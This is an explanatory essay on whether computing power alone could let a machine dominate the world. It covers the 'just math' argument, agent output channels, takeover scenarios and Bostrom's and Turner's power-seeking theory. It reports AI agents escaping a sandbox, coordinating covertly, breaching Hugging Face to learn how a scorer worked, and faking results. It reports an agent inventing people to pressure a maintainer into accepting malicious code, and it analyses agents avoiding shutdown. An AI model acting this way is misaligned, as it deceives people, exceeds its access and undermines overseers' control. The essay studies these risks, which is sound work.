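# Does Computing Power Alone Confer the Capacity for World Domination?

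## What is the argument, and which fears does it answer?

Computing power, or compute, is the number of basic operations a machine can perform in a given time. Engineers often count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The largest supercomputers perform more than a billion billion of these every second. Since at least the 1960s, people have worried that such a machine might come to rule its makers. "World domination" is a loose term for that outcome, but it can usefully be defined as lasting control over the world's main decisions that no opponent or coalition can take away.

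A common reply to the worry that computing power could confer world domination is that computers do arithmetic, which doesn't look like a way to rule anyone. A faster computer does arithmetic faster, and a quantum computer does an unusual kind of arithmetic, using superposition and interference to solve certain kinds of problem in fewer steps. Part of this reply is plainly right, but people use it to support two conclusions of very different strength, and in response to different fears.

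### Where the fears come from

The pattern for this fear comes from fiction. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) and its 1970 film adaptation, the United States hands control of its nuclear missiles to a computer, which links up with a Soviet counterpart and uses the missiles to force both governments to obey. In the *Terminator* films, the military network Skynet turns its makers' weapons on humanity. Neither plot depends much on the computer's speed. In both, people connect the computer to weapons before anything goes wrong, and the writers give it a purpose. According to the common reply, a real computer lacks both the weapons and the purpose.

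The stories still shape how people explain their fears. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a report on an Associated Press-NORC poll, quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota. He used "Terminator" to describe what people are afraid of and said he couldn't control where the technology went, though his own main worry was self-driving trucks. About 8 in 10 adults in the poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

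Forecasters gave the fear a more respectable form. In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo any human at every intellectual activity could also design better machines. The first such machine would therefore be the last invention people need to make, provided it stayed docile. His argument depends mainly on intelligence, the ability to find effective solutions to many kinds of problems, and only secondarily on processor speed. Later forecasts emphasized speed. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated in 1998 that a computer would need about 100 trillion instructions per second to match the human brain, and expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil put the figure at 10 quadrillion calculations per second. He extrapolated from falling hardware prices and predicted a "singularity" in 2045, when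 machine intelligence would vastly exceed human intelligence.

Neither Kurzweil nor Moravec quite claimed that enough operations per second make a mind, or that more would let it dominate, though a reader who remembers only the graphs could think so. Kurzweil wrote that sufficient hardware was necessary but not enough, and expected the software to come from the study of the brain. Moravec relied on the observation that AI programs had tended to improve as fast as researchers got faster machines. On that account, speed helps people find procedures that work but doesn't replace those procedures.

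Quantum computing revived the fear of raw speed. In the 2022 *Foreign Policy* article *Why Quantum Computing Is Even More Dangerous Than Artificial Intelligence*, technology entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa and Stanford legal scholar Mauritz Kop urged governments to regulate the technology before it reached the wrong hands. They predicted machines that would finish in seconds what takes a conventional computer millions of years, and they relied on the popular but misleading picture of a device that tries all the combinations at once.

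Wadhwa and Kop feared more modest harms from such a machine than the title suggests. They described stolen bank records, exposed private messages and passwords, and a hostile government able to break much of the encryption that protects digital systems. They dismissed the idea of conscious computers and called present AI "as self-aware as a paper clip". They went further only on quantum computing combined with AI, writing that faster training of large models could in theory lead to something more revolutionary than the machine sentience that worries other critics. They did not say what that would be.

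Within days, a columnist for The Next Web replied in *Counterpoint* (2022). The columnist agreed that quantum computing could threaten humanity but thought AI much more dangerous, because anyone with an internet connection can train and deploy a model, while a quantum computer costs millions or billions of dollars, which keeps nearly everyone out. The columnist also wrote that quantum computers "only promise to speed things up". Both sides assume that people would do the harm, but they disagree about which tool more people can get.

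Even so, the claims in headlines kept growing. Kop and Wadhwa (2023) returned to the subject in *Fortune* with *How to prevent quantum-A.I. hybrids from taking over the world*. The article mentions "preventing A.I. from taking over" once, in a list that also includes climate change and equality of opportunity. It identifies the threat to cybersecurity and privacy as the best understood, and is mostly about principles for responsible research. It does not describe how a hybrid would take over anything.

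In *The morality of quantum computing*, Scott Aaronson, a theorist of quantum computing, printed a letter from Richard Horan, a humanities teacher who had read Aaronson's *New York Times* article on quantum machines. Horan asked how much closer the doomsday clock would move to midnight once engineers could harness an exponential number of amplitudes (the quantities that a quantum computer manipulates). He named no weapon or villain, and was worried by the size of the number itself. Aaronson answered that such a machine, unlike a nuclear weapon, will not directly kill anybody. It would give codebreakers an advantage until everyone switched to new codes.

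### What surveys measure

Opinion polls show how widespread the fear is, though the results depend heavily on wording. For *AI* (2026), YouGov interviewed 1,099 adult US citizens online between March 31 and April 2, 2026, with a margin of error of 3.8 points. It asked how concerned they were, if at all, about the possibility that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Forty-five percent were concerned (18% very and 27% somewhat), 22% were not very concerned, 16% were not at all concerned, and 18% were not sure.

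Six months later, a national poll of adults got a far higher number on a similar question. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 73% were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

Wording probably accounts for a good part of the gap. "Could potentially threaten" is a much weaker claim than "will cause the end of", and 18% of YouGov's respondents answered "not sure", while about 2% of Quinnipiac's were unaccounted for. Some of the gap may reflect growing alarm, since Quinnipiac published its poll after well-publicised warnings about rogue AI agents. But when Quinnipiac asked in March and again in September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, the answers barely changed. A third poll also suggests that wording matters. *Most Americans say AI is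 bad for society, oppose more data centers*, from The Pulse of NH, reported an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos survey in which 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI.

None of these questions mentions domination or computing power. People do not seem to fear computing itself. In YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), a survey of 2,177 adult citizens in February and March, 72% rated the effects of computers on their own lives as positive. In the April survey, only 31% expected the same of AI. Many people also think that AI has or will have qualities that, according to the common reply, a calculator lacks. In the same survey, 54% thought AI already was, or was very or somewhat likely to become, more intelligent than people, and 40% thought that some AI systems already were conscious or definitely or probably would be.

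People worry more about humans using AI to do harm than about AI doing harm on its own. Quinnipiac found 52% more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% more concerned about autonomous agents. CBS News, in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), reported the same order from a survey of 2,051 adults. Most worried that AI models would harm people on their own, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. In YouGov's April survey, 74% of those asked were very or somewhat concerned about AI concentrating power in technology companies, far more than were worried about the end of the human race.

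### The argument, premise by premise

Laid out in steps, the common reply runs like this.

1. A computer only performs mathematical operations.
2. Mathematical operations do not by themselves move anything, want anything or command anyone.
3. Whatever dominates the world must be able to move things, want things and command people.
4. A quantum computer also only performs mathematical operations, though different ones.
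5. So neither an ordinary computer nor a quantum computer has a route to world domination.

Versions of the first premise appear in serious discussion as well as in conversation. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) collects arguments against worrying about AI, including the remark that current systems are "relatively simple mathematical objects" trained on huge amounts of data. The sceptic quoted there concludes only that such objects do not look like a recipe for a system that keeps improving itself. The paper, which sets out to rebut the sceptics and deals with each one quickly, replies that some new technique could soon change this, with no safeguard ready. The five-step argument is broader than the sceptic's remark because it is meant to cover all computers, including ones that nobody has built.

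Premise 1 is true of the processor, but it is less clear what "only" adds. A computer that sends an email performs only operations in its circuits, and "sending an email" is another description of the same event. Premise 2 depends heavily on the words "by themselves". It also combines three claims, one about movement, one about wanting and one about command, and a person might accept some and reject others.

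Premise 3 is close to a definition, but it can be disputed. Power is the ability to bring about outcomes in the world, including through other people's obedience or cooperation, which is where rulers get most of theirs. It is also open to dispute whether a machine would need to want something as a person does, or only to behave as if it did. Premise 4 only extends the argument to quantum machines, so if the first three premises fail for ordinary computers, the argument fails for quantum ones too.

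Another step in the argument goes from "no obvious route", which is how people usually put the conclusion in conversation, to "no route". "No obvious route" describes what the speaker has thought of. Other routes may still exist, just as a novice can lose to a chess master without seeing beforehand how it will happen.

### Two machines

A count of operations leaves out which algorithm a computer runs and how people use the results. A national weather service, for example, may run its forecasts on a supercomputer that performs more than ten thousand trillion floating-point operations a second. Its algorithm, the step-by-step procedure the computer carries out, divides the atmosphere into boxes, calculates the pressure, temperature, wind and moisture in each box a few minutes ahead, and repeats this until the forecast covers a week or more. Forecasters receive the results as maps and tables.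 If the service doubled the machine's speed, it could use smaller boxes or run more forecasts.

A single server with perhaps a tenth of that speed might run an AI model, a program whose numerical parameters are set by training on data rather than by hand. A second program gives the model a goal, a mailbox, a web browser and an account with some money in it. This program turns the model's output into actions, such as sending a message or making a purchase, and returns the results to the model as its next input. Together, the two programs form an agent, a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal and receives their results. The agent might order parts or hire a stranger to assemble them.

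Only the slower machine can do any of that, although both spend their time multiplying and adding numbers. They differ in their algorithms and their output channels, which are the means by which a computation changes something outside the computer, such as text that people read, network access, payments, and machinery. The weather computer also has an output channel, since a hurricane forecast can lead people to evacuate a city. But unlike the agent's program, which selects messages for their effects, the forecasting program does not select forecasts for their effect on the city.

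Speed still matters. If the weather computer had the agent's software and the right connections, it could run many copies of the agent at once, or let one copy work through many more options before each step. Compute multiplies what an algorithm and its connections already allow. Jim Hefferon, one of Aaronson's readers, made the best case for Horan along these lines. He wrote that computers in the 1970s mostly printed paychecks and kept inventories, but that mass surveillance became practical once they were vastly faster and more numerous, much as the railway and the aeroplane changed societies in ways that walking faster never could have. That seems right, and it is a reason to take large increases in speed seriously. In Hefferon's example, though, an intelligence agency supplied the purpose, the legal cover and the access to people's devices.

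An agent's power cannot be inferred from its intelligence either. An agent with excellent judgement and ten dollars can buy about ten dollars' worth of goods and services, and get whatever else it can persuade people to do for free. For domination, it would need what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to permit complete control of the world. Operations per second do not measure how close an agent is to that lead.

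### A weak conclusion and a strong one

Step 5 contains two claims. The weak one is that computing power is not sufficient for domination, so a machine could have any amount of it and still rule nobody. The strong one is that no computing machine could ever dominate, whatever software it ran and whatever people connected it to. People move from the weak claim to the strong one without noticing because they express both as "it's only a computer".

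The weak conclusion follows if domination requires even one thing that operations don't provide. The example of the weather computer establishes this unless someone can show that more speed alone would give the computer purposes and followers. "By themselves" can stay in premise 2, but the argument doesn't need the "only" in premise 1.

The strong conclusion drops the words "by themselves". Its defender must show that at least one of the three abilities is out of reach for every possible computing machine, so that no program, connection or human helper could ever supply it. Because one is enough, people who argue for the strong conclusion tend to pick one ability and argue that no machine could ever have it. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, for instance, who hold that AI will never rule the world, deny that a machine can have a will, as the University at Buffalo reported in *New book co-written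 by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022). A critic has to show that some machine could have all three abilities together, or that domination doesn't require all three.

| Premise | Compute is not sufficient | No computing machine could dominate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Computers only perform operations | Can do without "only" | "Only" must cover the whole system, with everything people attach to it |
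| 2. Operations do not by themselves move, want or command | Must hold for one of the three | Must hold for one of the three, with "by themselves" struck out |
| 3. Domination requires all three | Must hold for that same one | Must hold for that same one |
| 4. Quantum computers only perform different operations | Extends the result to quantum machines | Extends the result to quantum machines |

A written mobilisation order shows why the weak conclusion does not establish the strong one. The order is only ink on paper, and no quantity of ink is sufficient to invade a country. Written orders still play a part in invasions, because the general staff and the army provide what the ink lacks. Someone who wants the strong conclusion about computers has to explain why nothing could do for a machine what the army does for the order, and "it is only mathematics" does not explain that.

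The two conclusions also answer different fears. If the weak one is true, reaching a certain number of calculations per second does not by itself enable a machine to rule the world, and the amplitudes alone give Horan no reason to worry. It does not answer the fear in *Colossus*, where the government first connects the missiles to the computer. The strong conclusion, if anyone could establish it, would answer the fears of both Colossus and Skynet. But it would not answer Wadhwa and Kop's fear of a hostile government, or the fears of the 52% in Quinnipiac's poll who worry more about what people will do with AI, because in those cases people choose the goals and give the orders, and the machine only has to calculate.

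## Can a machine that only calculates affect the outside world?

The second premise of the common reply is that mathematical operations do not by themselves move anything, want anything or command anyone. Whether a machine can want something is a separate problem. Whether it can move things or command people depends on whether a calculation can have effects outside the computer, which is easier to check. A calculation can have such effects, but only if other things are in place, most of which people have supplied so far.

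### "Just math" and "just chemistry"

*Aren't AIs "just math"?* gives a typical answer to the premise that an AI only calculates. According to this web page, an AI is strictly speaking a physical machine whose operations mathematics can describe, much as chemistry describes what happens in a brain. The page is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence, a system far better than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field, would kill everyone.

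When a chip multiplies two numbers, voltages change in its transistors, and the voltages that represent the result can switch on another device. A digital thermostat does little except compare two numbers, but it can warm a house because somebody wired it to a boiler. A brain also depends on what it is connected to. It only sends electrical and chemical signals, and a person whose nerves no longer reach any muscle can think but cannot lift a cup. If needing a boiler means that a thermostat cannot affect the world by itself, then a brain cannot either, because it needs muscles.

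The fallacy of composition is the assumption that a whole must have, or lack, whatever its parts have or lack. People sometimes commit it when they defend the premise by arguing that no quantity of multiplication can give an order because no single multiplication does. One person can carry any plank of a ship but not the whole ship. The page's own example is a photograph of flowers, which still shows flowers even though its file contains only ones and zeros.

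Some inferences from parts to whole are sound. If every brick in a wall is red, the wall is red. Anyone who alleges a fallacy of composition therefore has to show that arranging the parts can add the disputed property. This is easy to show for effects outside the computer, since every lift and cash machine is an example, but nobody has an example for domination.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the word "deepity" for a statement that seems profound because it has two meanings, one true but trivial and the other important but false. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Anna Karenina, a Book Like Any Other* applies the word to "AI is just linear algebra". In the trivial sense, ChatGPT does multiply matrices, just as *Anna Karenina* is ink on paper. The important meaning would be that the system contains nothing to study except the matrices, and a listener who accepts the trivial meaning may come away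 believing this one too.

The essay goes too far in calling the second meaning false on the ground that nobody knows what emerges when simple elements interact on an enormous scale. If nobody knows, that meaning is only unproved. "A computer only performs mathematical operations" is a clearer case of a deepity. It is trivially true of the processor, but if it means that computers change nothing except numbers, the thermostat shows that it is false.

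None of this establishes that any machine could dominate anybody. The page for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that "mere chemistry" landed on the moon and invented nuclear weapons, and asks where a sceptic would draw the line for mathematics. That is a fair question for someone who claims to know of a line. But chemistry also describes things that can do neither, and the moon landing took the work of some 400,000 government-funded people. Being made of chemicals did not stop them, but it does not explain how they succeeded.

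According to the same page, people do not yet understand how complex behaviour arises from the simple parts of a neural network. If so, neither side can work out from the arithmetic what the whole machine will be able to do. The comparison with the brain removes a supposed barrier, so the strong conclusion, that no computing machine could ever dominate, needs other support. The comparison does not affect the weak conclusion, that computing power is not sufficient.

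### From arithmetic to an email

Suppose a small firm uses an agent to handle its bills, and the agent receives an invoice with a mistake in it. The agent's language model must produce the next word of its output. A real model scores tens of thousands of words and word fragments, but this example uses only three: "email", "pay" and "wait". The model calculates the scores by multiplying and adding its parameters and the numbers that represent the invoice's text. The scores are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, respectively.

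The next step turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + e^{z_3}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of option $i$ and $p_i$ is its probability.

| Next word | Score | *e* to the power of the score | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
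| email | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.66 |
| pay | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| wait | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.10 |
| Total | | 11.21 | 1.00 |

The formula keeps the options in the same order, makes every value positive and ensures that the values add up to one. The computer then draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.66 selects "email", one from 0.66 up to 0.90 selects "pay", and anything higher selects "wait". If the number is 0.41, the computer adds "email" to the text in its memory. Nobody outside would notice anything yet.

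The agent's second program, which is hand-written, treats certain words in that text as commands. When it finds "email", it logs in to the firm's mail account and sends the model's next sentences to the supplier. On Tuesday a clerk at the supplier reads the message and issues a new invoice. If the random number had been 0.80, the program would have sent the money from the firm's bank account instead.

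There is no physical boundary between calculation and the outside world, since the mail server and the clerk's computer also calculate. Until the second program logs in, the model's numbers affect only other numbers in the same machine. Logging in with the firm's password gives the program authority, so other people's machines treat its message as coming from the firm. If the firm takes the password away, the model still calculates the same scores and the computer still picks the same word, but no message is sent.

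Companies that build agents make a similar distinction between calculating and acting. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "sandboxes", isolated virtual computers that carry out the actions a model selects and limit what those actions can affect outside. A faster chip or a better model would not let the agent pay a bill from an account it cannot reach, unless it found a way to get unauthorized access.

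### A computer with no hands

A machine that can send emails is still far from commanding an army. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, gave what has become the standard answer to this objection in his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016). He wrote that a lone human among lions gets eaten, but a superintelligence would start out surrounded by human civilisation and could use it. It could persuade people, and Alexander cited Hitler's oratory as a lower limit on what a superhuman persuader might achieve. It could also spread copies of itself through the world's computers until it controlled the ones that target nuclear weapons, and then use that control to bargain.

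As for money, he pointed to Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, who published a design on an internet forum, kept some of the currency and became a multibillionaire.

*How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, another page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives the other usual part of the answer, which is that an AI could get people to act for it. It could pay, trick, blackmail or simply ask them, much as crime bosses have run their businesses from prison. The page also mentions the users who demanded the return of ChatGPT-4o, a flattering model, after OpenAI switched it off. Neither the model nor anyone else had organised them, but they had to appeal to OpenAI because it controlled whether the model ran.

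AI agents now hire people. Andon Labs, an AI start-up, signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and handed it to an agent called Luna, which posted job listings and held telephone interviews, according to Blooloop's *Andon Market*. Luna also decides what to sell and at what price, though not always well, as the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) suggests. Luna selects the staff, but Fortune (2026) reported that the two full-time workers are legally employees of Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. If the company ended the experiment, Luna would have no shop and no one to instruct.

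People can also persuade machines. According to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026), people quickly manipulated an earlier agent that Andon Labs and the AI company Anthropic had put in charge of a vending machine in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom.

Alexander's examples are weaker than they look. Hitler had a party, a paramilitary force and eventually a state, and most orators never take over a country. Nakamoto also wrote working software, and the coins became valuable only because other people chose to use them. A person can own a fortune in Bitcoin without being able to command anyone. The story about computer viruses assumes that a virus that can infect many computers can infect all of them, including military computers kept off the internet to prevent this.

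The crime boss recruited his men before he went to prison, and they know what happens to people who disobey him, whereas a stranger hired through an anonymous email can simply quit.

Alexander's answer is also partly circular. He assumes a mind as far beyond Einstein as Einstein was beyond the village idiot, then infers that it would find some way to get what it wanted. Perhaps it would, but this conclusion depends mostly on the assumption. One reader of the FAQ objected that if a machine could simply hack into a nuclear base, so could a human, and that humans have a long record of killing each other. This is a good objection to treating the machine as the only danger, but it is less reassuring about the machine itself, which might succeed where human hackers had failed.

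Alexander is more convincing on the proposal to lock a superintelligence in a cave with no internet connection and a few trained guards. Such a machine would be useless until somebody acted on its answers. If it supplied the formula for a cancer drug that a company made and doctors injected into millions of patients, it would have affected all of them without hands or a network. Limiting the machine's contact with the outside gives people some protection, because they could test the drug first, but they would still act on its answers because they wanted the drug.

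Computers are gaining more ways to affect the outside world. The security expert Bruce Schneier has argued since 2016 that the internet amounts to a world-sized robot, which senses through devices such as cameras and thermostats and acts through devices such as drones and cars. In *The World as a Robot*, Schneier (2023) wrote that language models had upgraded its "thinking" part that year. According to *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, the newest models are beginning to control robot bodies competently, though researchers still dispute how well. Machines are still weak at physical upkeep. The newsletter Understanding AI observed that few if any robots can fix overhead power lines or replace failing servers. A reader who quoted this proposed banning robots that could, so that computers would go on needing people.

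### What agents did in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test required each agent to find and exploit a weakness in a piece of software, and some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI had relaxed its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. It had placed each agent in a sandbox without internet access, but it let the agents use an internal, internet-connected service for installing software. Agents found ways to leave each other messages on the service and to reach the internet through it.

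Three outside researchers, two from the testing organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI reading the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The researchers had to rely for much of the reading on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, so the finer details are less certain than the totals.

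In their explanation, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automatic scorer worked. The agents could already produce the right answers by cheating, but they believed the scorer would check how they had got them. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for ready-made solutions, and adds that its version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing. The agents were not trying to rule anyone in either account.

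The agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Their calculations also produced orders that were obeyed, though only by other programs. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and another, which had hesitated to run unauthorised code, went ahead after a fellow agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, and a few sabotaged the transfer of private data.

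The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. On July 20, OpenAI traced it to its own agents and locked away the main model involved, a research prototype it had never planned to release. OpenAI had missed earlier chances. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents exchanging messages, and its repairs in early July removed one message board, but agents had set up another by July 8.

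Later that month, agents reached real targets by a different route at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so they did not have to break out of anything. The institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 actions outside the limits of the test, spread over 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two.

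In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of harm. It stopped every run within an hour of its first alert, but the activity had already gone on for about three days. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that the task could not be solved within the rules, but agents also misbehaved when the instructions were correct. The institute cannot yet tell how far the agents understood that the people they contacted were real.

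Access and supervision made a large difference in both cases. When OpenAI repeated its test with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get, the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This is encouraging for products on sale, but less so for laboratories, which regularly remove these protections to test their models. Such incidents also extend beyond two laboratories. METR had documented 44 cases of agents from major developers acting against their users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results, according to The Decoder. One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot".

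The incidents were only small steps towards lasting control. The agents at OpenAI controlled parts of two companies' systems for a few days, and those at AISI failed to persuade any maintainers. All of them ran on computers that other people owned and could switch off. To keep control, they would have needed computers beyond their makers' reach, electricity and repairs for those computers, and a way to keep access even if an administrator changed the passwords. But they were trying to pass a test, not to keep control, so their failure to keep it is weak evidence about what agents with that aim could do.

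## Could a calculating machine seek power without a will of its own?

The agents in these incidents had a task to finish, and nobody has shown that they wanted anything in the way a person does. In Digital Trends' *Why AI will never rule the world*, the philosopher Barry Smith argues that a machine without a will cannot have an evil will, and that without an evil will there is nothing to fear. He allows that people can fear machines as they fear guns, but says they should then blame whoever builds and programs the machine. Smith denies machines a will on mathematical grounds. In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) claim that nobody can model a will in equations.

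John Searle, a philosopher of mind, reached a similar conclusion in 2014 when he reviewed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, quotes Searle as saying that such computers have, "literally speaking, no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". Searle concluded that they therefore could not rise up and kill people by themselves. According to Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, Searle accepted that human misuse can make computers dangerous, just as it can make fire dangerous.

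Other sceptics accept that machines may become intelligent but deny that intelligence brings ambition. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in 2015 that stories of robot takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence (quoted in Shermer 2017). He also described goals as "extraneous to the intelligence itself" (quoted in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords*, 2016). In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured it, whereas AI systems never went through natural selection. They compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal fight for dominance but do not make it want to. They also mention female Asian elephants, which are clever but live in cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy.

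The elephants are good evidence that intelligence alone doesn't produce a desire to dominate. They are weaker evidence for Zador and LeCun's claim that robots will remain under human command even in the worst case, because a machine might gather power for reasons other than instinct. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) made a similar complaint about Searle, objecting that his review hardly touched Bostrom's ideas. MIRI, a research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, was a party to the dispute, but the objection is fair because Bostrom's argument does not require a machine to feel or wish for anything.

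### How a chess program "wants" to win

"Wanting" can mean a conscious wish, or it can mean behaviour that reliably steers towards a result. A chess program can want in the second sense while presumably feeling nothing. Suppose one has learned by playing millions of games against itself, given only the rules and who won. Before each move it examines many continuations, estimates its chance of winning from each, and picks the move with the best estimate. If an opponent attacks its queen, it will usually move the queen to safety or get something in return. It does this because positions with a queen lead to more wins, although nobody programmed it to value queens.

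Searle could accept all of this and still say that the program literally has no motivation. He might be right, but the program can still beat its opponent. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks why a very intelligent machine could not play chess, write emails and direct air traffic without wanting to do any of it. Perhaps it could, in which case a lack of desire is poor evidence about what a machine will do, and Smith's inference from "no evil will" to "nothing to fear" fails.

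The same chess program also shows why steering towards a goal need not be dangerous. If someone reaches for the plug when the program is about to win, it goes on calculating moves, because those are its only options and it models nothing beyond the board. An office agent with a mailbox and a command line has many more options, and some of them could affect whether it keeps running.

### Means that suit many ends

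In 2008, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would probably show certain "basic drives", tendencies that are present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned a similar idea into two theses. According to the first, the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine could have the sole goal of counting the grains of sand on a beach.

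This is close to Pinker's claim that goals are extraneous to intelligence. Bostrom and Pinker therefore share a premise but disagree about what follows from it.

Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because these would increase an agent's chance of reaching its goal for a wide range of final goals and situations. His list includes survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. If an agent's goal lies in the future, the agent can usually do more to achieve it if it is still running then, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it places no value on its own existence. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its goals, since an agent with new goals would stop working for the old ones.

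Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He noted that most people have no urge to file a tax return but do so to avoid trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else they want to do.

In the computer science doctoral thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Alexander Turner (2022) applies this to a machine imagined by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. The machine's only task is to prove a mathematical conjecture, and it converts the whole planet into computers to improve its chance of success. Turner comments that the machine has no "ill will". It searches for the plan most likely to produce a proof, and any plan that leaves resources to humans scores lower. This answers Smith directly, but it relies on three large assumptions: that the goal has no limit on time or resources, that the search includes plans to seize the planet, and that the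 machine can carry one out.

The conclusion does not always hold for more ordinary goals. Gallow, a philosopher, imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Developing new technology or hoarding resources first would be irrational, because it would delay the milk. Bostrom's thesis allows for such cases, since it covers only a "wide range" of goals. The dispute is about how wide that range is and whether it includes the goals that real machines will have.

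### A theorem about keeping options open

Alexander Turner, Logan Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to answer part of this question with mathematics. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that makes a series of choices. The model has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the chosen action. A reward function $R$ assigns a number to every state, and a discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count.

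A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy collects the largest possible total of discounted rewards. The symbol $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ stands for that largest total when the agent starts in state $s$. Turner and his co-authors then defined the power of a state as the agent's ability to achieve a range of goals from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

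The symbol $\mathbb{E}_R$ means an average over all the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent gets no credit for the state it starts in. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

In a small example, a robot stands at a junction with two buttons. "Off" puts it in a permanent shutdown state. "On" takes it to a corridor with three rooms, and it can enter any one of them and stay there for good. Each state gets a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

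In the shutdown state, the robot receives one fixed reward forever. This reward averages 1/2, so the state's POWER is 1/2. From the corridor, the robot can pick the best of three rooms. The highest of $n$ uniform draws averages $n/(n+1)$, so the corridor's POWER is 3/4.

How often would "on" be the better button? Suppose that the robot maximises its average reward over an endless run, so that the brief moment in the corridor doesn't matter. "Off" is best only if the shutdown reward is higher than the rewards of all three rooms. Four independent draws from the same continuous distribution are equally likely to be the highest, which gives

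$$P(\text{off is best}) = \frac{1}{4}, \qquad P(\text{on is best}) = \frac{3}{4}.$$

The corridor's POWER is also 3/4, but this is a coincidence of the uniform distribution. The three-in-four chance holds for any continuous distribution.

The same result follows without drawing anything at random. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four end states in 24 orders, and the highest reward lands on shutdown in six of them. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove a similar result for a slightly more complicated environment that also has four places to stay. For every reward function, at least three-quarters of its rearrangements make it best to avoid shutdown. The share rises when there are more places to go. They suggest that in the video game *Pac-Man*, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best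 to die immediately.

The robot in this example has no fear of death and no desire for power. Staying on is usually the better choice because it can lead to more of the possible best outcomes. The theorem therefore shows that an agent could favour survival without any of the instincts that Zador and LeCun discuss.

Turner and colleagues conjectured that when future rewards count almost as much as present ones, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. But they conceded that they did not yet formally understand if, when or why a policy that seeks POWER would disempower anybody else.

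### Nobody draws a machine's goals at random

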